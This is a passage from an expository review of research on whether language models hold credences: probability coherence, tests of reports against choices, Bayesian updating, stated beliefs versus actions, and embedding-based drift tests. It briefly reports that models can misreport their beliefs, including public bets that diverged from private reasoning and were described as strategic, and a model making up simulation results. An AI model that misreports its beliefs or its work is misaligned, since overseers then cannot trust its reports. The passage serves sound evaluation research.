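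Even a discrepancy of 0.01 permits a Dutch book, so measuring the size of the discrepancies is more useful than checking whether a Dutch book is possible. In the label experiment by Li and colleagues, the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when the probabilities were read from the first token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the difference was 0.064. Jev returns slightly different numbers for identical requests, but its discrepancies were about five times what this noise alone would produce.

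A discrepancy can also be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats a negated question as another way of asking the original one. If a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the two answers give different estimates for the claim, 0.7 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose each forecast earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. A trader who replaces both estimates with 0.555 gains about 0.095 in total, whether or not the claim is true.

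If the numbers an agent reports are incoherent, they can't all be its credences at one time. The agent might still have a reasonably stable credence that it reports badly, and we can also use its choices to find out whether it does.

### Testing reports against choices

The simplest test is whether an agent bets in the direction of its stated belief. Yamin and colleagues developed a stricter test of whether the reported probability could be the one guiding the agent's choices. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate context window, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition as present, diagnose it as absent, or decline to decide. They assumed nothing about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, and they allowed for some randomness in its choices.

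The first condition, sufficiency, is that once an observer knows the agent's credence, the agent's choice should add no information about the true state of the world. In symbols, a ⊥ θ | p, where a is the choice, θ the true state and p the reported probability. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the model's diagnoses used information that its reports left out.

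The second condition is monotone choice. The difference in expected utility between diagnosing a patient as ill (a₁) and as healthy (a₂) is

p · [u(a₁, ill) − u(a₂, ill)] + (1 − p) · [u(a₁, healthy) − u(a₂, healthy)]

This is a straight line in p, so it can't rise and then fall as p increases. If a model becomes more likely to diagnose illness as its reported probability goes from 10% to 30%, and then less likely as it goes from 30% to 60%, no fixed preferences combined with those reported probabilities will explain its choices. For three possible actions, Yamin and colleagues used a more general version of the condition, called cyclic monotonicity.

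Yamin and colleagues proved that whenever both conditions hold, some agent with suitable preferences could hold the reported probabilities, act on them and produce exactly the same data. Researchers therefore have nothing further to test within a single task unless they can access the model's internals or make assumptions about its preferences. Meeting both conditions is still weak evidence that the agent believes the probabilities it reports. An agent that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would satisfy sufficiency, and they concede that a sophisticated agent could meet both conditions while deliberately misreporting.

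The test covered four diagnostic tasks. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real patient data, while the tasks on fever and crying in children used probability networks built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues predicted whether each patient was ill from the reported probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6% for the others. The average reduction was 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotone choice, six were consistent with choices that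 never moved in the wrong direction, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

The same models were also tested on whether their reported probabilities were consistent with one another, apart from any decision. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of diabetes at 10% if the patient exercises and 30% if not, and thinks the patient is equally likely to exercise or not. Without information about exercise, it should put the risk at 20%. The models' reports departed from this rule by considerably more than a statistical baseline did, and the models that did best on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can apparently act on its reported probabilities fairly consistently even when those probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

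If sufficiency fails, the reported number isn't the agent's exact credence, but the agent may still have one. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.34 and it reports 0.3, because it rounds or because its reports vary. Its diagnosis still depends on 0.34, so the diagnosis contains information about the credence that the report omits. Researchers can therefore treat the report as one imperfect measurement of an unobserved credence.

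### Sixteen outputs and one latent belief

Smolin and Wilder represent an agent's belief about each case by an unobserved number z between 0 and 1, and treat every answer and choice as a noisy sign of z. Examiners can estimate a student's ability from many exam answers in much the same way. If the agent behaves as though it has a belief, an estimate of z from some of its outputs should predict the others.

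They used three domains with 500 cases each. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and assesses whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and assesses one of the players. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions will have the higher average outcome.

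For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from separate prompts. Three prompts asked for the probability directly, one as a number, one as a choice between ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these just asked the model to decide, for instance whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. In one version of one problem, the model is told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In another, it is offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In the third, it is told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. An agent that maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes at a credence of 20% in all three.

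For yes-or-no decisions, the link between belief and choice is

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

where a = 1 means yes and logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β.

If α = ln 2 and β = 1, the switching point is where logit(z) = −ln 2, which means odds of 1 to 2, or z = 1/3. At z = 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Adding ln 2 to the log odds doubles the odds to 3 to 1, so the model answers yes with probability 0.75. A larger β makes the probability of a yes change more steeply around the switching point. With β = 4 and α = 4 ln 2, the switching point is still 1/3, but the odds of a yes at z = 0.6 are 3⁴, or 81 to 1.

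The reported probability varies around a mean of z, which fixes the scale of the latent belief. These restrictions matter because, if the formulas were flexible enough, a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 outputs, and success would not be evidence of a belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters from one set of cases. For each new case, they estimated z from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 by chance. The most capable of the nine models they tested scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and some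 failed to give usable answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, all 16 outputs were readable in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and the analysis used only those cases.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the model to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted choices in the third. They also tested predictions in domains left out of the fitting. For the most capable language models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both the presentation and the domain were new. This is hard to explain by a separate habit for each type of prompt, because habits learned for cost instructions wouldn't determine where a language model should start accepting bets.

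They also checked how much the 16 outputs add to asking the model for a probability. In the best models, the reported probability accounted for over 90% of the concordance above chance. For example, if all the other outputs together gave a concordance of 0.90, the reported probability alone would give more than 0.86. Weaker models' reported probabilities predicted their other outputs considerably less well.

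The models also differed in their estimated switching points. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose switching points Smolin and Wilder plotted, switched from no to yes close to the instructed probabilities. Weaker models switched at different points depending on how the prompt described the same decision, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. They still chose yes more often as z rose. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, although they may not hold them as probabilities or follow instructions precisely when acting on them.

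### From prediction to belief

For an interpretationist, predicting a model's behaviour this well comes close to showing that the model has a belief. But the prediction can also succeed for other reasons, because a patient's age and medical history affect every answer the model gives about that patient. If 16 unrelated habits each made one answer depend on the patient's age, the answers would still rise and fall together, and z would partly measure how ill the patient looks.

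Two results count against this explanation. The predictions for new presentations were accurate, and in a separate branching experiment, choices generally fitted reports from the same passage of reasoning better than reports from another passage about the same case. A more direct test would be to predict a model's decisions from the patient's details alone, then measure how much adding z improves the predictions.

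A model might also consistently misreport its beliefs. Because the report sets the scale of z, a model that always reported half the odds it acted on would still be highly predictable, and α would account for the difference. If told to switch at 20%, it would seem to switch at about 11%, because it would report odds of 1 to 4 as 1 to 8. This would happen however the prompt presented the decision, whereas a dislike of gambling would raise the switching point only for bets. The strongest models switched close to where they should in all three presentations, which is evidence against this kind of misreporting, at least when they have no reason to mislead.

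Smolin and Wilder also tested whether one latent number per case was too simple, first by giving each case two and separately by replacing the straight-line formula with a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. They then applied a version of the sufficiency test to z and found that, for highly capable models, the choices contained little information about the true state that was not already in z. The average relative violation was below 5%. Together with the earlier failures of sufficiency, this suggests that a belief estimated from many outputs is a better candidate for what guides choices than any one report, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

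The results cover only unknowns with two possible answers, for which a single number is a natural summary of belief. An agent looking for a bug in a program may be considering dozens of causes, and its beliefs would form a distribution over them. Each decision was also a single response to a fixed description, and the model could not call tools or observe consequences. A coding agent's credences should change as it works, and a method that estimates one z per case does not show whether those changes make sense.

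### Updating as the context grows

Bayes' rule defines how a credence should change with evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that a door is open, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears a click that it considers three times as likely if the door is open as if it is closed. Its odds should become 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43. Researchers can ask a model for all the quantities in this calculation and compare its final report with the result, without knowing whether the door is open.

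In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for several ways of having models update on evidence. They call the departure from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. Some ways of updating were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow learned rules of thumb, which often led to better performance on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate, so applying Bayes' rule exactly carries its errors forward. A large gap could therefore mean that the model updated badly, or that it updated sensibly but misreported how strong it took the evidence to be.

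Reasoning before answering makes a large difference to how coherently a model updates its beliefs. Filbry and colleagues had models try to identify an animal in a game of Twenty Questions. After each answer, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the candidate animals with those implied by its own judgements of the individual answers. Without reasoning, the two sets of probabilities diverged substantially after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten. On an invented protein-classification task with a known correct answer, reasoning models came close to the exact Bayesian result. When the calculation was too hard to do without code, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it got good approximations once it could run code. An agent with tools may therefore update its beliefs much more coherently than the same model answering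 directly.

A model's probabilities can also change as its context grows, even when the added text contains no new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers still in view. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.7 and samples an answer from its own probabilities, its next probability for that option should still average 0.7 across the possible answers, which is called the martingale property. Instead, the models' probabilities drifted early in the sequence. This is a problem for any experiment that checks whether a belief is stable by repeating a question within one conversation.

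The order of the evidence can matter too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that puts one compelling item at four positions in an otherwise identical list of ten. The model's final belief ought to be the same each time. A second test pairs an item with a copy that reports the opposite effect, and checks whether the two together shift the model's belief as much as their separate shifts imply. Models that forecast well overall weren't necessarily consistent on these tests.

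Most tests with known answers don't separate consistency from ability, because a model can look inconsistent just by getting something wrong. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this by writing multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They then extended the context and checked whether the model's beliefs stayed consistent. Larger size alone didn't help, although *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often. Further training on code and mathematics did make beliefs more consistent, but the models that received it also made more logical errors in the text they wrote. A researcher who checked only the written reasoning for contradictions would therefore conclude that the training had made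 the models less consistent.

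## Whether stated beliefs predict actions

If a model's answer to one question about what it believes reliably predicted its actions, researchers could often skip the many questions needed to estimate a latent belief. Several groups have tested this by asking a model a question and also giving it a decision that the answer should bear on. Agreement between the answers and the decisions ranged from good to none.

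### Statements and actions before and after a debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether taking in a lot of text changes a model's statements and actions. They measured both before and after the model did one of four activities. In the debate condition, the model argued for ten rounds with a model from another developer that started from the opposite view. In the persuasion condition, the other model tried to change the tested model's position using one technique, such as supplying facts or citing respected people who agreed. These two conditions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models refuse on safety grounds, each run three times.

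In the reading condition, the model read up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political works, including Marx's *Capital* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. In the research condition, it searched the web for material about one of them. The model answered questions about 51 policies, such as gun control, before and after the reading or research.

The model stated a belief by choosing between a supporting and an opposing statement. Geng and colleagues measured its behaviour by either asking what it would do in a situation or giving it simulated tools. In one task, it worked at a border checkpoint, where it could list, inspect, and approve or deny applications. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which of the two statements the decision fitted. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and behaviours that changed.

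| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: behaviours | Reading: statements | Reading: behaviours | Research: statements | Research: behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

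After debate, GPT-5 changed more of its statements than its behaviours, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that the changes in behaviour align with the changes in stated belief, but in their results section they call the two misaligned. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that an agent can deny any change in its position while making different choices.

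The persuasion results suggest that statements and behaviours respond to different things. Across debate and the five persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed between 54.7% and 72.7% of its statements, and Claude between 15.1% and 29.3%. Both models changed between 36.7% and 43.9% of their behaviours. The choice of technique had a statistically significant effect on statements (p = 0.004) but not on behaviours (p = 0.98). Citing respected people changed the fewest of Claude's statements but was followed by the most changes in its behaviour. The analysis covered only two models, so it could have missed a small effect on behaviour.

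### What the shift rates leave out

A model can change its statements and its behaviours at similar rates without changing both on the same items. If GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its statements and 40.6% of its behaviours, both could have changed on as many as 40.6% of the items, or on none. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, both would change on about 22% of items (0.547 × 0.406). Geng and colleagues report the separate rates but not the overlap, so we can't tell from their figures how well a changed statement predicts a changed action. In the reading condition, the rates also cover different sets of questions, since the percentages for statements are out of 51 policies and those for behaviours are out of about 39.

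The overlap would not be enough without also knowing whether each statement matched the behaviour at the start. Suppose a model says a city should stop an unlicensed street performance but allows it when playing a city official. If a debate then persuades the model to say the performance should go ahead, its statement will match its behaviour, even though only the statement has changed.

Some answers will also change by chance. To find out how many, researchers would need to ask the same questions twice with nothing in between, or with an equally long conversation about something irrelevant. Geng and colleagues report no such baseline. On AIhub, Geng cites statistical tests as evidence that the shifts are not noise, but the tests for individual models in the paper's appendix compare the proportion of changed items with zero. A proportion can't be negative, so any random changes would make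 it greater than zero.

Other experiments give a rough idea of the missing baseline. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when researchers repeat a clear-cut question. Geng and colleagues' dilemmas have no obviously correct answer, so answers to them are likely to vary more. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, sampling 20 replies to each. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model's replies favoured the same action more than 91% of the time on average. At that rate, two replies picked at random would differ at most about 16% of the time (2 × 0.91 × 0.09). If answers to Geng and colleagues' questions vary about as much, chance can't explain GPT-5's 54.7% change rate after debate, but it could explain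 many of the changes after reading and research.

Chance may explain a larger share of the changes in behaviour than of the changes in statements. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its statements after reading and 1.7% after research, but changed its behaviours at almost the same rate after both. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its behaviours after each of the 14 works, whatever the work's politics. But some of the changes in behaviour look real. Grok 4 changed 64.1% of its behaviours after *The Conservative Mind* and 10.3% after *The Second Sex*, and GPT-5 and Claude changed more of their behaviours after more rounds of persuasion.

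Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement with each policy from 0 to 100, as a check on their statements. After reading *Capital*, Grok 4 switched sides on 27.5% of the policies, but its average rating moved by only 0.1 points, so many of those switches may not reflect a change of view. After *The Conservative Mind*, it switched sides on 47.1% and its average rating moved by 54.7 points, which is much better evidence of a change.

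### Bets that contradict a forecast

A probability determines which side of a bet to take, unlike a policy opinion, which leaves open what to do at a border checkpoint. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100 and the market's probability for the event, and told it to bet according to its own beliefs.

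If a bettor's probability p is higher than the market's probability m, it should bet on the event happening. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake this fraction of it:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

With p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, the stake is $18.30. If p is below m, the bettor should bet against the event. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side implied by its stated probability at most 79% of the time. The GPT models often chose the wrong side in more than half of their bets.

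Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could bet correctly by offering them unfair odds on a fair coin. Six of the seven always chose the right side. The models' choices of side also correlated at about 85 to 90% between instructions to maximise their expected money and instructions to maximise its expected logarithm. Their bets were therefore more consistent with each other than with their forecasts.

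But the two prompts differed in more than whether they asked for a bet. Only the betting prompt showed the market's probability. A sensible forecaster might treat that as evidence and move partway towards it, which would reduce a bet but not reverse it. If a model's estimate is 0.6 and the market's is 0.45, any compromise is still above 0.45. The betting prompt Pal and colleagues print also contains one worked example, in which the bettor backs "Yes". Some models may have copied it, which would make their bets stable but unrelated to their forecasts. The coin-toss test, whose prompt has an example for each side, wouldn't have detected this.

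Whether a model looks consistent can also depend on how researchers measure its confidence. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers and checked whether the models were more likely to defend the answers they were more confident in. A score of 1 means that a model was always more likely to defend a more confident answer, and −1 means the reverse. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they measured its confidence by how often it repeated an answer across 100 attempts, but −0.89 when they used the probability that it would call its answer true.

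These are mostly older models, and Smolin and Wilder found far fewer such conflicts in the most capable models they tested. But in Pal and colleagues' results, models whose token probabilities more closely matched how often events occurred tended, if anything, to bet less consistently with those probabilities.

### Predicting how a character will act

Social scientists sometimes use language models to simulate human subjects. One way to predict how the simulated people will behave is to ask the model. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this approach with the trust game. A player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and chooses how much to send back.

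Mannekote and colleagues asked three models how traits such as age or education would affect the amount people sent. They then had each model play 50 characters and compared the predicted order with the actual order, for example which age group sent most. The typical rank correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Explaining the game first didn't improve the predictions. These correlations are imprecise because some traits have very few values, and a trait with two values can only score 1 or −1.

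The models also overestimated how much a character's openness to experience would affect payments. When Mannekote and colleagues asked for predictions in dollars, all three models overestimated, by more than 50 percentage points, the share of the variation in payments that this trait would explain.

Showing the models their own predictions before they played had mixed effects. The correlation between predictions and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2 27B. When the models were given slightly altered predictions instead, their play matched those predictions poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30. Telling a model what to believe about its characters therefore did not reliably change how it played them.

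In another test, the models predicted their own moves as a particular character over several rounds, and their errors were generally larger for later rounds. A model can make such errors even if its beliefs about people are stable. For example, it may believe that older people send more money but still play a particular older character as stingy because of the character's other traits. The experiment mainly tests whether a model can predict how it will play a character, which is only one possible use of a stated belief.

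### Questionnaires about traits

Psychological questionnaires are a useful comparison, although they measure general tendencies such as caution rather than beliefs. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers were highly repeatable and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

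People then rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The models' self-descriptions were reliable but mostly not valid, as their average correlation with these ratings was .09 across the 25 models. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but with so few models even that could be due to chance. For guardedness, on which the ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

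Contreras also had language models rate the samples. Self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated .53 with the models' ratings but only .18 with people's. Geng and colleagues used a language model to classify behaviour, so they would have needed human ratings of the same behaviour to rule out a similar bias. Their model's task was easier, though, because it only had to match a decision to one of two statements. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 judgments of this kind by hand and found them all correct.

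Taubenfeld and colleagues matched their questions to behaviour more closely. They turned each questionnaire item into a statement about the advice a model gives, then wrote dilemmas to test that statement. All 25 models rated themselves low on recommending impulsive actions, but most chose the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed. A generally cautious adviser might still choose the quicker option in slightly more than half of such close cases. Better evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

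Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models' scores on broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about their behaviour, but their answers about what they intended to do in a specific task often predicted it. The 11 models received the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table shows how strongly the answers about the specific task correlated with behaviour. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of session predicted its behaviour in the other.

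| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence honestly | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Going along with a group | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The models described their tendency to go along with a group fairly similarly in both kinds of session (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in view. The questions had apparently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. A researcher who tested this only within one conversation would have mistaken that influence for a stable disposition.

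For stereotyped associations, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias, in both kinds of session. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable but no better at predicting behaviour.

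### Why a statement and an action can differ

Suppose an agent clearing disk space says that an old file is no longer needed but doesn't delete it. One explanation is that the statement misreports what the agent believes. The agent may have answered carelessly or had a reason to sound more certain than it was. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), when models stated their confidence of winning a debate as public bets, the bets differed from the numbers in their private reasoning about 20% of the time, and the reasoning sometimes described the bet as strategic.

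A model can also report a belief poorly because it uses numbers differently in different settings. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. In less capable models, these seemingly incompatible responses may sometimes express one latent belief on different scales. If an estimate built from several answers predicts the action much better than any single answer, the agent may have a usable belief that it reports badly.

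The agent might instead believe exactly what it said but have a different preference from the one the researcher assumed. If it cares much more about not losing data than about saving space, even a small chance of being wrong is a reason to keep the file. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. Researchers testing this explanation therefore have to limit what the agent could want, as Yamin and colleagues did by assuming its preferences stay fixed.

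A task constraint can produce the same gap between stated beliefs and actions. The agent may lack permission to delete files, or its instructions may tell it to keep everything. In the border checkpoint scenario from Geng and colleagues' experiment, the agent denied entry to an applicant without the required documents, and the judge took this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who wanted looser controls might also have followed the existing rules. The available answers can also be a constraint. In the street performance dilemma, the official could allow the event, scale it down or stop it, but the judge had to assign every decision to one of two statements, so a compromise could count as either position.

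To check for a constraint, researchers can give the same model a version of the task in which the rules allow both actions and each action clearly fits only one of the beliefs. The locked door in Okcu and colleagues' grid world comes closer to this than a policy question does, because walking into a locked door achieves nothing under any immigration policy or code of conduct.

The last possibility is that the agent has no single belief about the file. It may answer "no longer needed" when someone asks and judge more cautiously when it is about to delete something, without either response distorting the other. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to look for this using Twenty Questions. Researchers tell a model to choose an object secretly and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model can give consistent answers throughout the game without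 having chosen an object, because each answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

A simpler test is to repeat the same question in fresh conversations. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that models given narrow additional training often took incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety when asked the same question again. If a model's statements vary this much, a mismatch between one statement and one action is weak evidence of a real conflict, because the next statement might have matched. If the statements and actions are each consistent when repeated but still conflict with each other, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher then has to consider whether the report, the agent's preferences or its constraints explain the conflict before concluding that the agent believes different things in different settings.

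## Comparing an agent's outputs with text embeddings

Agents mostly write free text, and two answers that make the same point rarely use the same words, so it is harder to check whether an agent has given the same answer twice than it is with yes-or-no answers. Text-embedding models, also called encoders, turn each answer into a vector, and researchers can compare answers by the distance between their vectors. Some researchers track how far an agent's answers to a fixed set of questions move over time. Others score each text by whether it lies closer to a statement that supports a claim or to one that opposes it.

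### Measuring how far an agent's answers have moved

Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, studied a method for comparing language models by their answers. Researchers put the same questions to every model several times, embed each answer, and average the vectors for each question. The distance between two models then depends on how far apart their average vectors are:

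D = √( Σ ‖x_q − y_q‖² )

Here x_q and y_q are the two models' average vectors for question q, and the sum runs over all the questions. The same formula can compare one agent at two times. Suppose there are two questions and each vector has two numbers. Between January and June, the agent's average vector for one question stays at (0.6, 0.8), while its average vector for the other moves from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.4). The distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

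Multidimensional scaling turns the table of distances into a map, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from the distances between its cities. It places each model as a point in a space of a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the original distances as closely as possible. This map is called the Data Kernel Perspective Space. Rotating it leaves every distance unchanged, so its axes have no meaning of their own.

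Acharyya and colleagues proved conditions under which the map converges as researchers collect more answers. The main condition is that the variance of a model's answers, averaged over the questions and divided by the number of answers per question, must shrink towards zero. The form it converges to depends on the chosen questions and encoder, and the proof doesn't show that distances on the map correspond to differences in belief.

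Averaging embeddings also discards information that matters for belief. An agent that always writes "the door may or may not be open" could have nearly the same average vector as one that writes "open" half the time and "locked" the other half. The first agent seems to have a middling credence, while the second may have no stable credence.

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the method to agents that change. Their Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space puts every agent at every time on one map, so an agent's movement between two times is the distance between its two points. Answers vary by chance, so the two points will differ a little even if the agent hasn't changed. To find out how large a chance difference can be, Bridgeford and Helm pool the agent's answers to each question from both times, shuffle them, and split them into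 two groups of the original size. They measure the distance between the groups and repeat this many times.

If the agent hasn't changed, the real distance should look like one of the shuffled distances. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of shuffles and k is how many of them gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If 9 of 999 shuffles did, p is 0.01.

### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

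Bridgeford and Helm tried the test on 99 agents, each combining the language model Ministral-8B-Instruct with the tweets of a member of the US Congress. For each question, software found the two most relevant tweets the member had posted by a cutoff date and put them in the prompt, which also told the model to answer concisely as that member. Bridgeford and Helm repeated this for 14 cutoff dates, at the end of the first and third quarters of every year from 2018 to 2024.

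ChatGPT wrote three sets of 100 questions, about public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. Each agent answered each question 25 times at each date, for about 3.5 million answers per set. If COVID-19 changed the agents' views, their answers about public health should have moved most in the first two years of the pandemic. The candy questions were a control for general drift, such as changes in how politicians write.

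The agents changed on all three sets of questions, including the ones about candy, but the timing of the changes differed between sets. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how much the agents changed on average, then checked whether the largest changes fell closest to April 2021, the midpoint of the pandemic's first two years. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the interval closer to April 2021 always has the larger change and about 0 if closeness makes no difference.

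| Questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

A tau of 0.51 means that roughly three-quarters of the pairs of intervals were in the expected order. Tau was clearly different for candy, but much less clearly so for general politics, because with only 13 intervals the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

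Bridgeford and Helm interpret the result as consistent with an effect of COVID-19 on opinions about public health. But only the tweets in the language model's prompt changed, and new tweets can change what an answer is about without changing the view it expresses. In one example, the agent playing Representative Brendan Boyle in April 2020 explains how perceptions of risk affected compliance with quarantine. Its prompt included a tweet about a parade that spread infection in his hometown a century earlier, and it wrote about people seeing COVID-19 harm their communities. An agent with the same opinion of quarantine in 2019 could not have mentioned COVID-19.

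The candy questions can't rule this out because they only control for changes that would affect answers on any subject, and a pandemic gives politicians something new to mention about public health but not about candy. To separate a change of subject from a change of opinion, researchers would have to compare answers that mention COVID-19 but take different positions on, say, compulsory quarantine.

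### How often the test is wrong

At the usual threshold, a test should give a false positive in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. In Bridgeford and Helm's simulations, their test did so in 5 to 10% of these cases. The excess arises because shuffling one agent's answers also alters the table of distances used to make the map. They corrected this by using half of the answers to set the map's coordinates and the other half to run the test.

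The correction brought false positives down to about 5% but made the test less sensitive. In one simulation, the share of real changes it detected fell from 91% to 78% with 20 answers per question, and from 97% to 94% with 50. For the members of Congress, Bridgeford and Helm kept the uncorrected test with 25 answers, accepting extra false positives to avoid a fourfold increase in computing costs. Some of the changes they found in individual agents are therefore probably spurious, although false positives alone wouldn't make the changes cluster around the pandemic.

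A change in a single belief is easy to miss. In simulations with 20 questions, the uncorrected test detected 93% of changes when the answers to every question shifted. When on average only one question in 20 shifted, by the same amount, it detected 8%, hardly more than its false-positive rate. It detected 92% when the shift on the affected question was about four and a half times as large. Researchers who want to know whether an agent believes that a door is locked should therefore ask several questions about the door, because a small change in that belief would probably go undetected in a broad questionnaire where the other answers stayed the same.

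Bridgeford and Helm also built a test for whether a group, such as all the Republican agents, has changed between two dates. It takes twice the average distance between members at different dates, then subtracts the average distance between members at the first date and the average at the second. To estimate what would occur by chance, it randomly swaps the two dates for each agent. This test takes much less computation, and its false-positive rate stayed near 5% in simulations. But it compares the group's overall spread of positions, so it would detect little or nothing if two agents exchanged views.

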